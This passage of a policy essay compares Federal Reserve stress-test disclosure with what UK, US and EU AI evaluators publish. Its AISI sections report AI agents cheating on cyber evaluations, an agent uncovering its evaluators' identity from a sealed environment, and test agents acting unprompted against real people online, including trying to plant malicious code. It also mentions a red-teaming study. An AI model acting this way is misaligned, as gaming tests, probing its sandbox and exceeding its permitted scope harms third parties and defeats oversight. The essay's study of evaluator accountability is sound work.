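For years the Federal Reserve disclosed its stress test scenarios but kept how its models worked largely secret. It had to give banks each year's scenarios by February 15, and in 2013 it published a policy on how it designed them. Officials would first choose a path for unemployment and then make the other variables broadly consistent with it. From 2019 it also published the loss rates its models produced for groups of loans and for hypothetical loan portfolios. Banks still could not see the equations they needed to reproduce their own results.

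According to Hintze (2026), in *Fed's Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as 'Step in the Right Direction'*, the largest banks had sought these changes for years, and Randal Quarles, the former vice chair for supervision, had argued for them inside the Federal Reserve. On December 23, 2024, the Federal Reserve's board announced that it would propose taking public comment on its stress-test models and scenarios. Banking groups still sued the next day, arguing that the models and scenarios in effect set capital requirements, so the board should have proposed them publicly and considered comments, as it does with other rules.

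The proposal followed on October 24, 2025. With it, the board released the factors, equations, variables and coefficients in its models, and it approved the package six to one, with Barr dissenting, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, regretted that the board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", in a statement quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

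On February 4, 2026, the board adopted scenarios for that year's test that were very similar to its proposed ones. Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) reported that the board also voted to keep banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models. The test went ahead in June, but its results did not change any bank's buffer.

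The board adopted two final rules on September 30, 2026, again by six votes to one, and described both as largely similar to the 2025 proposals (Federal Reserve, 2026). The first requires the board to invite comment each year on scenarios and on material changes to the models. The second bases the buffer on the average of a bank's two most recent annual results, starting in 2028. According to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, the board chose that date so that it would average only results from models that had been through public comment.

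The banking groups told an Ohio federal court on December 3, 2026, that they were dropping their case, according to Hill's *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (2026).

### What the board has promised

The commitments are specific, but they cover only one supervisory tool. The table combines the terms of the 2025 proposal with the final rules' requirement for public comment.

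| Material | What the board must do |
|---|---|
| Stress-test models | Publish comprehensive documentation every year |
| Material changes to the models | Invite public comment |
| Annual scenarios | Publish them for comment before making them final |
| Results for each bank | Publish a summary, as the Dodd-Frank Act already required |
| Changes to the models that are not material | Include them in the yearly documentation, with no duty to invite comment |
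| Confidential data that banks submit for the test | No duty to publish |
| Examination reports, ratings and findings | No duty to publish |
| Staff's reasoning and disagreements about a particular bank | No duty to publish |

The board can also reject the comments it receives. Its duty is to listen before deciding, which leaves the decision with officials.

Because the promise is in a codified rule, the board could drop it only through a public procedure and with reasons that a court might review. The promise is also unusually likely to be enforced, since a bank whose capital requirement rises because of an unpublished model has an obvious reason to sue. This is probably the closest bank supervision has come to the self-binding commitment that Kane wanted. But banking groups were suing the board for much the same disclosure when it adopted the rule, so it is hard to say how much of the promise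 was voluntary.

### Gaming and stagnation

Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 6 percent in a severe recession, but the Federal Reserve's model predicts 6 percent for one and only 3 percent for the other. A bank that can read the model moves $20 billion from the first kind to the second. Its projected losses fall by $600 million and so does its required capital, ignoring taxes and the floor on the capital requirement. The bank's loans are as risky as before, but it can now pay $600 million more to shareholders.

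Every model that supervisors use to assess banks has errors. While the model is secret, some errors will favour a bank and others will count against it. Once it is public, banks can seek out the errors that favour them, so the model becomes least accurate about the assets they choose to hold. If many banks find the same error, they will also hold the same loans and lose money at the same time.

Barr made a version of this argument before the proposal appeared. According to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*, he compared full disclosure to "handing out" the test in advance and warned that banks would have less reason to manage their own risks well. In his dissent that October, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he predicted that the test would offer "illusory comfort" because gaming and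 the board's choice of less conservative models would make its results too optimistic.

Barr also expects the stress test to stagnate, because officials who must publish a material change, take comments and answer them will change the models less often, while banks' risks keep changing. When the board froze the buffers in February 2026, Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, cited the freeze as proof that this was already happening, since banks would continue under outdated requirements. The freeze does show that public comment can cause delays, but it may have been a one-off, because the board was opening all of its models to comment at once and in future will need comment only on material changes.

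Scenarios can also become outdated. The 2013 policy based the severe scenario on American recessions since the Second World War, in which interest rates typically fell. SVB was vulnerable to rising rates, though it was not due for its first supervisory stress test until 2024. If the approach is fixed and published, a bank can see which risks the test will probably ignore, but an academic or a rival regulator can also point out the gap.

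Bowman and her colleagues thought the old arrangement had serious faults of its own. In *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*, Volkova reports Bowman's criticism of its limited transparency, large swings from year to year and lack of a meaningful way to appeal. The 2025 proposal added that banks which understood their requirements could plan further ahead, and that this could help them lend.

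The Federal Reserve expects the two rules together to cut the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about half. It could have achieved most of that reduction by averaging results over two years while keeping its models secret, so the volatility is a weaker argument for publishing them than it looks. If a bank's results are x₁, x₂ and x₃ in successive years, its averaged requirement changes by (x₃ − x₁)/2 from the second year to the third, instead of x₃ − x₂. When the results vary independently, the typical change is exactly half as large. When each year's result mostly builds on the last, the reduction is closer to 30 percent.

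There is no good evidence yet on how much gaming will occur. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that large banks' combined capital fell by the least since 2020 in the June 2026 test. Gaming could produce that result, but so could stronger banks, a milder scenario or changes to the models. Banks also had less to gain from gaming this test because it could not alter their capital buffers. The Federal Reserve expects the new rules to have no material effect on total required capital, but that estimate leaves out gaming if it assumes banks' portfolios stay the same. Researchers could check for gaming by measuring whether banks move towards loans for which the published coefficients predict smaller losses, compared with what they held before October 2025.

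### When secrecy discourages sound lending

Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams model a regulator's choice between revealing a stress test and keeping it secret in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023). In their model, banks game a test that is revealed, but a secret test can make a bank avoid investments that would benefit society, for fear of failing. The regulator can reduce this fear by making the secret test easier. Some disclosure may still be better, for example when banks have a strong appetite for risk or when capital shortages do little harm.

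In an invented example, a bank can make a sound loan, which earns it 2, or a reckless one, which earns it 4. If the loan makes the bank fail the test, the bank loses 10 instead. A strict test passes 75 percent of sound loans and 25 percent of reckless ones, while an easier test passes 90 percent of sound loans and 40 percent of reckless ones. When the test is secret, the bank knows these rates but not whether the model will pass the particular loan it is considering.

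| Test | Sound loan | Reckless loan |
|---|---|---|
| Secret and strict | Expected payoff −1, so the bank refuses | Expected payoff −6.5, so the bank refuses |
| Secret and easier | Expected payoff 0.8, so the bank lends | Expected payoff −4.4, so the bank refuses |
| Published and strict | The bank lends in the 75 percent of cases that pass | The bank lends in the 25 percent of cases that pass |

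The easier secret test works best here, because the bank makes the sound loans and avoids the reckless ones. Suppose instead that a reckless loan earns the bank 20. The loan's expected payoff is then 2 under the easier secret test, so the bank makes every reckless loan it can. Under the strict secret test the payoff is −2.5, so the bank makes no reckless loans, but it makes no sound loans either.

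Publishing the strict test may then be the best choice. If sound and reckless loans are equally common, and a sound loan is worth 3 to society while a reckless one costs 6, publishing the strict test yields an average of 0.75 per pair of loans. Keeping it secret yields 0, and the easier test loses 3. But if a reckless loan costs 12, publishing loses 0.75, and keeping the strict test secret is better.

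Barr and Bowman can both find support in this. Their disagreement depends on how much sound lending banks gave up because they couldn't predict the test, and on how much harm the gaming would do. Banks know better than anyone else how much sound lending they gave up, but they have a reason to exaggerate it. The Federal Reserve itself claimed only that openness "could" improve the supply of credit.

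### Delay, aggregation and reasons without test items

An agency has options between publishing everything immediately and publishing nothing. It can delay publication, combine information about many firms, or explain its reasons while withholding the test itself. Each option addresses some objections better than others.

| Remedy | Bank runs | Less frankness from firms | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
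| Delay | Answers it in most cases, once the bank has recovered or closed | Helps, but managers may still fear for their reputations | Helps only if officials have replaced the test by then |
| Aggregation | Answers it unless one bank dominates the total | Largely answers it | Answers it if the totals do not reveal the formula |
| Reasons without test items | Does not answer it if the reasons name a weak bank | Does little unless officials remove what the firm volunteered | Largely answers it |

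Delayed disclosure works well for examination files, because most of a bank's commercial secrets are out of date after five years. It works less well for stress-test models, because officials revise them gradually, so last year's equations would reveal much of this year's.

Publishing only aggregate figures protects individual banks, but outsiders learn little about individual decisions. The FDIC publishes the number and total assets of the banks on its "problem" list without naming them. Even these figures can point to a particular bank. In early 2018 the total assets rose by more than $40 billion in one quarter, and newspapers soon connected the increase with an American subsidiary of Deutsche Bank. Aggregate figures are more useful when they describe the supervisors' own work, such as how long examiners took to act after first recording a problem. An outsider could have learned from such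 a figure that supervisors were slow in general, though not that they were slow at SVB.

With its scenario policy before 2025, the Federal Reserve more or less gave its reasons without revealing test items. Outsiders could judge the approach but had to trust that the unpublished equations followed it. The Federal Reserve could have reduced the need for trust, without giving banks the coefficients, by publishing how far its past projections differed from banks' actual losses or by letting independent experts inspect the models in confidence and report publicly on their quality.

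For ordinary supervision, the remedies work better together. An agency could publish its criteria at once, figures on its timeliness every year, and each examination file after five years, with the bank's volunteered remarks removed. If a particular bank were still fragile then, the agency could extend the delay to avoid a run, and could be required to tell a legislative committee whenever it did so. Some loss of frankness would remain. That seems acceptable in exchange for being able to check the agency's work at all, but nobody has measured the loss.

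### Whom the stress-test disclosure serves

The banks that the Federal Reserve supervises asked for this disclosure, sued for it and withdrew the suit once they had it. Groups representing them praised the release of the equations and coefficients and said that the averaged buffers would let banks plan their capital more sensibly, according to 中财网's *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Independent researchers can also use the disclosure to look for places where the models are too lenient, which was hard to do before.

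But banks will probably make more use of it. They employ people who build such models, and a small change in a coefficient can be worth billions to them. Few people outside the industry gain enough from a stricter coefficient to spend weeks arguing for one. Shkabatur found the same imbalance in comments on other federal rules. The banking groups have already asked for changes to how the models treat income from credit cards, investment banking and wealth management. The Federal Reserve had invited comment on this kind of income when it made the rules final. The requested changes may well be accurate, but a model that projects more fee income will also project a smaller fall in capital, which leads to a smaller buffer.

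To check whether comments are shifting the test in the banks' favor, a supervisor could publish how much each material change to a model raised or lowered total required capital, and who asked for the change. A long run of reductions would not prove that the models had become too lenient, since the old ones may have been too harsh, but outsiders would know which changes to examine.

The disclosure also does not help outsiders hold examiners accountable. Outsiders can now examine the formula that sets a large bank's buffer, but they still cannot see whether an examiner noticed that the bank was ignoring its own risk limits, or what the examiner did about it. Banks have not sued for that information, and most would presumably oppose its release.

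## What government AI evaluators disclose about their own work

Banks sued to see the stress-test models because they stood to gain from reading them. Government AI evaluators face less pressure from lawsuits. Developers already learn privately what an evaluator found in their own systems, and others seldom have a reason to sue for the findings. The evaluators, or the politicians above them, therefore largely decide how much to disclose.

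The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under voluntary agreements with developers. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the European Union's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models, and it can demand access to those models.

### Which models AISI tests

Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that a minister set up AISI in November 2023 without legislation. AISI therefore has no statute of its own specifying what it must publish. In February 2024, it explained its approach to evaluations and said it would publish a selection of its results but keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. AISI thus stated in advance what kinds of information it would disclose, but remained free to choose which results to release.

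AISI has been fairly open about its general criteria for choosing models. In October 2024, its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* said that AISI focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, using the computing power spent on training as a rough guide, and acknowledged that this approach could miss other dangerous systems. But staff gave code names to each main company and each test of an unreleased model, so outsiders usually learn of a test only if AISI or the developer mentions it afterwards.

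AISI and its American counterpart published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. In January 2026, Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted these as AISI's only two detailed evaluations, although AISI had evaluated 22 models without naming them. That count slightly understates AISI's disclosures, because in November 2025 AISI had also described its alignment tests of three Claude models, one of them an unreleased version.

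Reports on named models became more frequent in 2026. They covered the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated attacks. AISI released its Mythos findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in The Indian Express. Publishing that quickly helps people decide how to defend their networks.

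Outsiders still don't know what share of an evaluator's tests they are seeing. Five published reports could cover nearly all of a year's tests if the evaluator ran six, but only one in twelve if it ran 60, and the evaluator chooses which to publish. If AISI tests a model and finds it unremarkable, or tests it badly, the public may never learn of the test. The American merger agencies left a similar gap when they seldom explained why they had let a merger go ahead.

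AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, fills part of this gap by combining results from two years of evaluations. It covers leading language models released between 2022 and October 2025. In the government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, called it the most robust public evidence yet from a government body on how quickly frontier AI is advancing. She may well be right, but readers learn much less from the report about whether AISI tested the right models or tested them carefully enough.

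### AISI's methods

AISI discloses far more about its tools than its 2024 statement suggests. It has made Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, freely available since April 2024. It later released dozens of ready-made tests and, in June 2026, parts of the engineering systems behind its work. AISI released all of these by choice, and other evaluators can use and criticise them.

AISI also publishes weaknesses in its own measurements. In July 2026 it wrote that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Another post showed that evaluations that limit how much computing an agent can use may understate what the agent can do. AISI also disclosed that an agent it had put in a sealed test environment in April worked out AISI's name and the identity of a staff member, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

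AISI withholds mainly the content of sensitive tests, because developers could game them. A developer that knew the questions could, for example, train a model to refuse exactly those. Barr objected to publishing the stress-test models for the same reason. A second reason, specific to AI testing, is that a full description of how to extract dangerous chemical knowledge from a model could help someone do it.

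Neither reason applies as strongly to AISI's plans for its tests. Before its staff get access to a model, they write down the background, tasks, scoring rules and expected form of the results, and research directors and outside advisers comment on the plan. AISI calls this preregistration. In medicine, researchers register a trial publicly so that readers can tell if they later changed what they were measuring. AISI's version is internal, so only the people involved can check this. Still, AISI has these records, while bank examiners kept none for many of their decisions about SVB.

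### Advice to developers

AISI passes its findings to the company concerned. Xander Davies, who leads a team that attacks models' safeguards, told the New York Times (republished in The Indian Express) that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". So AISI apparently knows, at least in part, whether developers act on its advice.

AISI does not routinely publish a list of its recommendations with the developer's response to each, though in September 2025 it described how it worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to improve their safeguards. More of this information comes from the developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6 and with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. These documents are a useful check on AISI, but the developers decide what to include, and a developer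 that ignored a serious warning would have little reason to mention it.

The British government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere commit the companies to working with AISI. AISI cannot force them to cooperate, and Rost found no mechanism that would require it to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses access to an unreleased model. Outsiders would want to know about a refusal, and disclosing it would not reveal any test questions. But an evaluator that depends on goodwill may hesitate to embarrass a company whose next model it hopes to test. Bank supervisors have less reason to hesitate, because they can compel a bank to hand over its records.

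### AISI's report on its own incident

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AI agents in a cyber test had been acting against real people and organisations on the live internet, which nobody had told them to do. The activity had begun on July 25, three days before anyone at AISI noticed. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in ten of 122 test runs and reports no evidence of real-world harm. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it.

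*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026), dated August 6, reports AISI's public disclosure of the incident. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, an accompanying 35-page technical report listed five possible contributing factors.

AISI's account is unusually frank about its own part. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' protections against misuse to measure the models' full abilities. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as they improved. Nobody had built real-time monitoring for this evaluation, and faulty instructions in some runs led agents to conclude the task had no legitimate solution. AISI identified a particular decision it should have reconsidered, whereas the Federal Reserve's reviewers found it hard to establish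 the root cause of the delays at SVB.

The August post doesn't say who was responsible for that decision, when they had last reviewed it or whether any colleague had objected. It also describes AISI favourably, as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices", and says the behaviour is precisely what AISI exists to uncover. This is partly fair, since AISI detected the problem itself and stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. But the evaluation was meant to compare two tests of hacking skill, and a general security alarm revealed what the agents were doing.

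AISI had made no promise that required it to publish any of this, and Rost had found before the incident that the UK had no effective system for reporting AI incidents. But staying completely silent would have been difficult, because the agents had left public traces, AISI had to contact GitHub, which hosted the software project, and OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed their own incidents. By Posner and Vermeule's reasoning, a disclosure is good evidence of an agency's motives only if a worse agency would have avoided it, and a worse agency would probably have published something here too. The admission about the outdated judgement is better evidence, because nobody outside AISI could have forced the agency to make it.

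AISI also promised to tighten controls on internet access, monitor tests as they run, and reassess how it designs them, which gave outsiders specific changes to follow up. On October 1, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that AISI had made all three changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most evaluations. It described the changes as conditions AISI had set for restarting its highest-risk tests. The August post had listed the same changes without making the restart depend on them, so readers could not have known from that post what AISI had to finish first.

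So far, the judgement that the changes work is AISI's own. In August, AISI said it intended to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, conduct an independent review, and that the two were still settling its scope. No such review appears in AISI's list of posts up to October 26, though the list includes an October 23 investigation into why the model behaved as it did. AISI also points readers to a separate analysis by Anthropic, which developed the model responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. A second organisation has therefore examined the matter, though it has its own interests here.

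AISI also said in August that it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that might have gone unnoticed. In the December 2025 press release, the government had announced that no models in AISI's tests "showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour". If the audit finds a case from before that announcement, the statement was wrong when the government made it, and only AISI can report the error.

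### CAISI's agreements and publications

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CAISI is still the more familiar name.

NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's mandate. The centre is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and assess foreign systems for security flaws and hidden behaviour. Outsiders can learn from this broadly what the centre tests and why, but the listed tasks do not include publishing the results.

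In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of developers' models, including some models that remained unreleased. The announcement describes testing models before and after release, in classified settings, and with their safeguards reduced or removed. It does not mention whether or when CAISI may publish its findings.

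The announcement disappeared soon afterwards. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that White House officials told CAISI to take it down. It also describes a broader order in June, when officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented a new executive order. CAISI had made no public commitment that these officials had to break or repeal, so they only needed to give an instruction.

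It is less clear how complete the halt was. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). But on July 23 the centre and AISI had published a joint assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and the centre's web page also carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released in mid-June. The centre also kept issuing guidance. On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things.

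Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are both Chinese, so the halt may have been temporary, or officials may have made an exception for foreign models. CAISI's recent public assessments focus heavily on Chinese systems, including several made by DeepSeek, while most of its work on American systems stays private. The main exceptions are the joint tests with Britain in 2024.

CAISI is most open about its work on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models, which are open-weight, so anyone with enough computing power can download and test them. This is close to the reverse of what outsiders need, because they cannot test unreleased American models themselves.

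Publishing an evaluation lets readers compare it with other evidence. In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI placed the model about eight months behind the leading American ones and concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared this with an independent index by the firm Artificial Analysis, which showed a roughly constant gap, and suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. Different tests can produce different trends without any bias, and CAISI relied partly on private tests. Readers can't make such comparisons for most of the 40 or more evaluations under CAISI's agreements, because the results are unpublished.

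CAISI publishes general guidance on its methods but withholds some test questions. Its partner Scale AI released a chemistry test of 600 questions in October 2026. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that models learn widely distributed tests, so it was important that they had never seen this one. That is a good reason to keep the questions secret, but it doesn't apply to which models CAISI tests or what it tells their developers.

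CAISI discloses very little about that advice. The May announcement mentions "driving voluntary product improvements" without naming any. Transformer found no vulnerabilities credited to CAISI in the documents that listed AISI's findings. CAISI may have found nothing, or found things that the companies or security officials preferred not to mention. Transformer also reports that CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model shortly before the Commerce Department restricted the model's export, but the results seem to have had little influence. Without the results, outsiders can't tell whether the officials ignored good advice.

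CAISI has published research on how models cheat in evaluations, but this concerns the weaknesses of tests generally rather than its own mistakes. In October 2026 it joined two security agencies in issuing ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate advanced AI agents. The last asks them to share details of incidents with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. CAISI evaluates such agents itself, so the advice would seem to apply to it. It could make a modest promise by publicly committing to follow the practice before it has any incident to hide.

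It is also uncertain who would make such a decision. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, and ABC News said the centre had no permanent leader. An informal chain of command makes it harder to identify who is accountable for explaining why a report did not appear.

### The unpublished NIST study

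Even before CAISI's halt, politics had reportedly kept some of NIST's work on AI from the public. In August 2025, Wired described a study that NIST had completed but not released. In the study, a few dozen researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems, an exercise known as red-teaming, at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave.

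People involved, some of them speaking anonymously, told Wired that the report was one of several AI documents NIST withheld for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. That explanation depends on their accounts, but there is much less reason to doubt that the exercise took place, because the organisers had advertised it openly.

The study also tested NIST's own framework for managing AI risks. According to Wired, participants who used it found some of its categories too loosely defined to be useful. A published report would therefore have shown outsiders a weakness in the agency's guidance. Even if every official acted with good intentions, they decided whether to publish after they knew the findings and who had won the election. Kane's bonded promise is meant to remove that choice.

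### The EU AI Office

The AI Office has legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a developer to hand over documents. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for reasons that include refusing access for an evaluation.

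The EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, while protecting trade secrets. The list does not have to show whether the AI Office has tested a model. When the Office demands access to a model for an evaluation, it must tell the developer the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the demand, but it does not have to tell anyone else.

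The Act requires the Commission to adopt formal rules on how evaluations work and how it selects outside experts. These rules are public, so outsiders can learn the procedure without seeing the tests. The articles on evaluations do not require publication of the results, or even of a summary like the one American law requires for bank stress tests.

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. It particularly protects trade secrets and source code, the effectiveness of inspections and audits, and public and national security. Officials may ask only for data they strictly need.

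Article 78 is somewhat narrower than the American rules on confidential supervisory information, which keep the examiner's ratings and letters secret along with the bank's data. It mostly protects what officials obtain from others, and would be hard to read as forbidding the AI Office to publish how many models it had evaluated, how long it took to act on a warning, or what mistake it had made. But its protection of inspections is broad enough that a cautious official could cite it to withhold information about almost anything still under way.

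Advice to developers may become public if a developer contests a fine in court. The European Commission can make a developer's promises to reduce a risk legally binding, and a developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The judgment would explain at least part of what officials had found and asked for. If developers prefer to settle, such judgments may be rare, as they became in American merger control.

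The Act does not require the AI Office to report its own errors as they occur. The Commission must evaluate how the Office is functioning by August 2028 and report to the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The Office is part of the Commission, so this is a self-assessment, like the Federal Reserve's SVB review, though the law set its date in advance. The European Ombudsman can also investigate complaints of maladministration. The Office's powers began four months ago, so it has had little time to build a record to compare with AISI's.

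### What outsiders can request

Freedom of information laws apply to all three bodies, but they mostly help people who already know what to ask for.

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers its records. Officials can withhold information to protect national security or commercial interests, often after weighing the public interest in release. They can withhold information that comes from or concerns the intelligence agencies without weighing that interest. These agencies include GCHQ, whose National Cyber Security Centre helped AISI with its security changes. As AISI works more closely with such bodies, officials can withhold more of its records.

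The US Freedom of Information Act covers CAISI through NIST and the Commerce Department. Agencies may withhold internal deliberations, classified records and confidential business information. CAISI works with some partners, including the non-profit OpenMined, under cooperative research agreements. Federal law allows an agency to keep certain commercially valuable results of these agreements confidential for up to five years, even when someone requests them under the Act.

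A recent case suggests that this route can be slow. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for records on the government's voluntary framework for testing AI and reached an agreement in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. That office is part of the White House, not CAISI, but outsiders who want to know why CAISI's reports stopped would probably need the office's records too.

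Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to documents held by the Commission, including the AI Office. The Commission can refuse if release would harm public security, commercial interests, or the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits. An overriding public interest in disclosure can outweigh the last two grounds, but not public security. EU courts have allowed the Commission to presume that whole categories of investigation files are confidential, such as those in competition cases. If they extend this presumption to the AI Act, requests for evaluation files will mostly fail while a case is open.

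### Whether AISI's accountability is adequate

Rost compares six arrangements for governing AI and rates AISI's accountability "adequate", the second of four grades. The comparison uses Bovens's test, which covers information, questioning and consequences. Rost bases the rating on scrutiny by a parliamentary committee and on AISI's published evaluations, open software and Trends Report, which in Rost's view provide more transparency than any voluntary regime.

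Most of that evidence concerns what AISI reveals about AI models, so it is weaker evidence that outsiders can judge AISI itself. A body can publish excellent findings and still hide which tests it skipped. Rost also names no consequence that AISI has faced for poor work. Bovens would count criticism by a committee as a consequence, but a committee cannot criticise a decision it doesn't know about.

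Rost's own scale arguably supports a grade of "strained" rather than "adequate". "Adequate" allows only minor gaps, while "strained" means deficiencies that existing mechanisms cannot address without reform. The absence of any duty to report a developer's refusal of access seems to be such a deficiency. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration "strong" for its oversight of medical devices that use AI. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions, keeps a database of reported harms and holds public committee meetings, so outsiders do not have to wait for it to volunteer information.

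These are one person's ratings, and Rost expects other analysts to disagree most often about the line between "adequate" and "strained". They date from April 2026, before the incident, and AISI's conduct since then supports a better grade on disclosing errors. "Strained" still seems closer for its selection of results and its advice to developers. Rost gives the same grade to the EU's AI Act, but mainly because developers assess many of their own systems and national authorities were slow to start work, so that grade is weak evidence about the AI Office itself.

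The table sets out the position of each body in December 2026. For the AI Office it gives mainly what the law requires.

| Question | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems does it test, and why? | Publishes general criteria and names some models, case by case | Publishes a broad mandate and names some models, mostly Chinese, case by case | The law requires a list of the riskiest models, but not of those tested |
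| What are its methods? | Publishes many tools by choice; said in 2024 that details would stay confidential | Publishes guidance by choice; keeps some test questions private | The law requires public rules of procedure, but not publication of the tests |
| Does it publish all results? | A selection, as it announced in 2024 | A selection, case by case; officials reportedly ordered a halt in June 2026 | No duty to publish results |
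| What did it advise, and did developers follow it? | Occasional accounts, case by case; developers disclose some of its findings | Very little, with no known promise | No general duty to publish; a court case could reveal some of it |
| What errors has it made? | Chose to publish a detailed incident report, then promised changes and reported on them | Publishes research on weak tests by choice; its advice on disclosing incidents is voluntary | The law requires a Commission report on how the Office functions by August 2028 |
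| Which information law applies? | Freedom of Information Act 2000 | US Freedom of Information Act | Regulation 1049/2001 |

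## What AI auditors and their public overseers must disclose

A government can also leave the checking of AI systems to private auditors, either by requiring developers to hire one or by giving an auditor's verdict some legal weight. Two US states and the White House took steps in this direction in 2026.

### Why two parties need watching

If a company hires a consultant to check its safety controls purely for its own purposes, it owes outsiders no account of the work. That changes when a law or a public authority relies on the result. A court may weigh the audit in a lawsuit over harm, or a regulator may take no action against the company because it passed. The auditor is then in much the same position as a bank supervisor, because a bad audit also harms people who did not choose the auditor and cannot see how it reached its verdict.

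Auditors also have a conflict of interest that bank examiners mostly lack, because the company they check usually chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) examines this conflict in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants went on to pollute less. The remedy may work less well for AI, because a pollution reading is easier to recheck than a claim that an AI model cannot help build a weapon.

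A public office can reduce the conflict by approving auditors, inspecting their work and removing bad ones. But outsiders then have to judge the office too. It may approve an incompetent auditor, or learn of bad work and do nothing. It also has a reason to keep quiet about a bad auditor, since it approved that auditor itself.

### The US audit regulator

The best-known precedent is the oversight of financial auditors. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation that answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects their work, and can fine or bar them. Inspections are annual for firms with more than 100 such clients and at least every three years for the rest.

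The PCAOB publishes a report on each inspection. The report describes audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion, without naming the clients. Inspectors may also criticise the firm's quality controls, meaning how it trains, supervises and reviews its staff. Under the Act, these criticisms stay private if the firm fixes the faults to the board's satisfaction within twelve months of the report.

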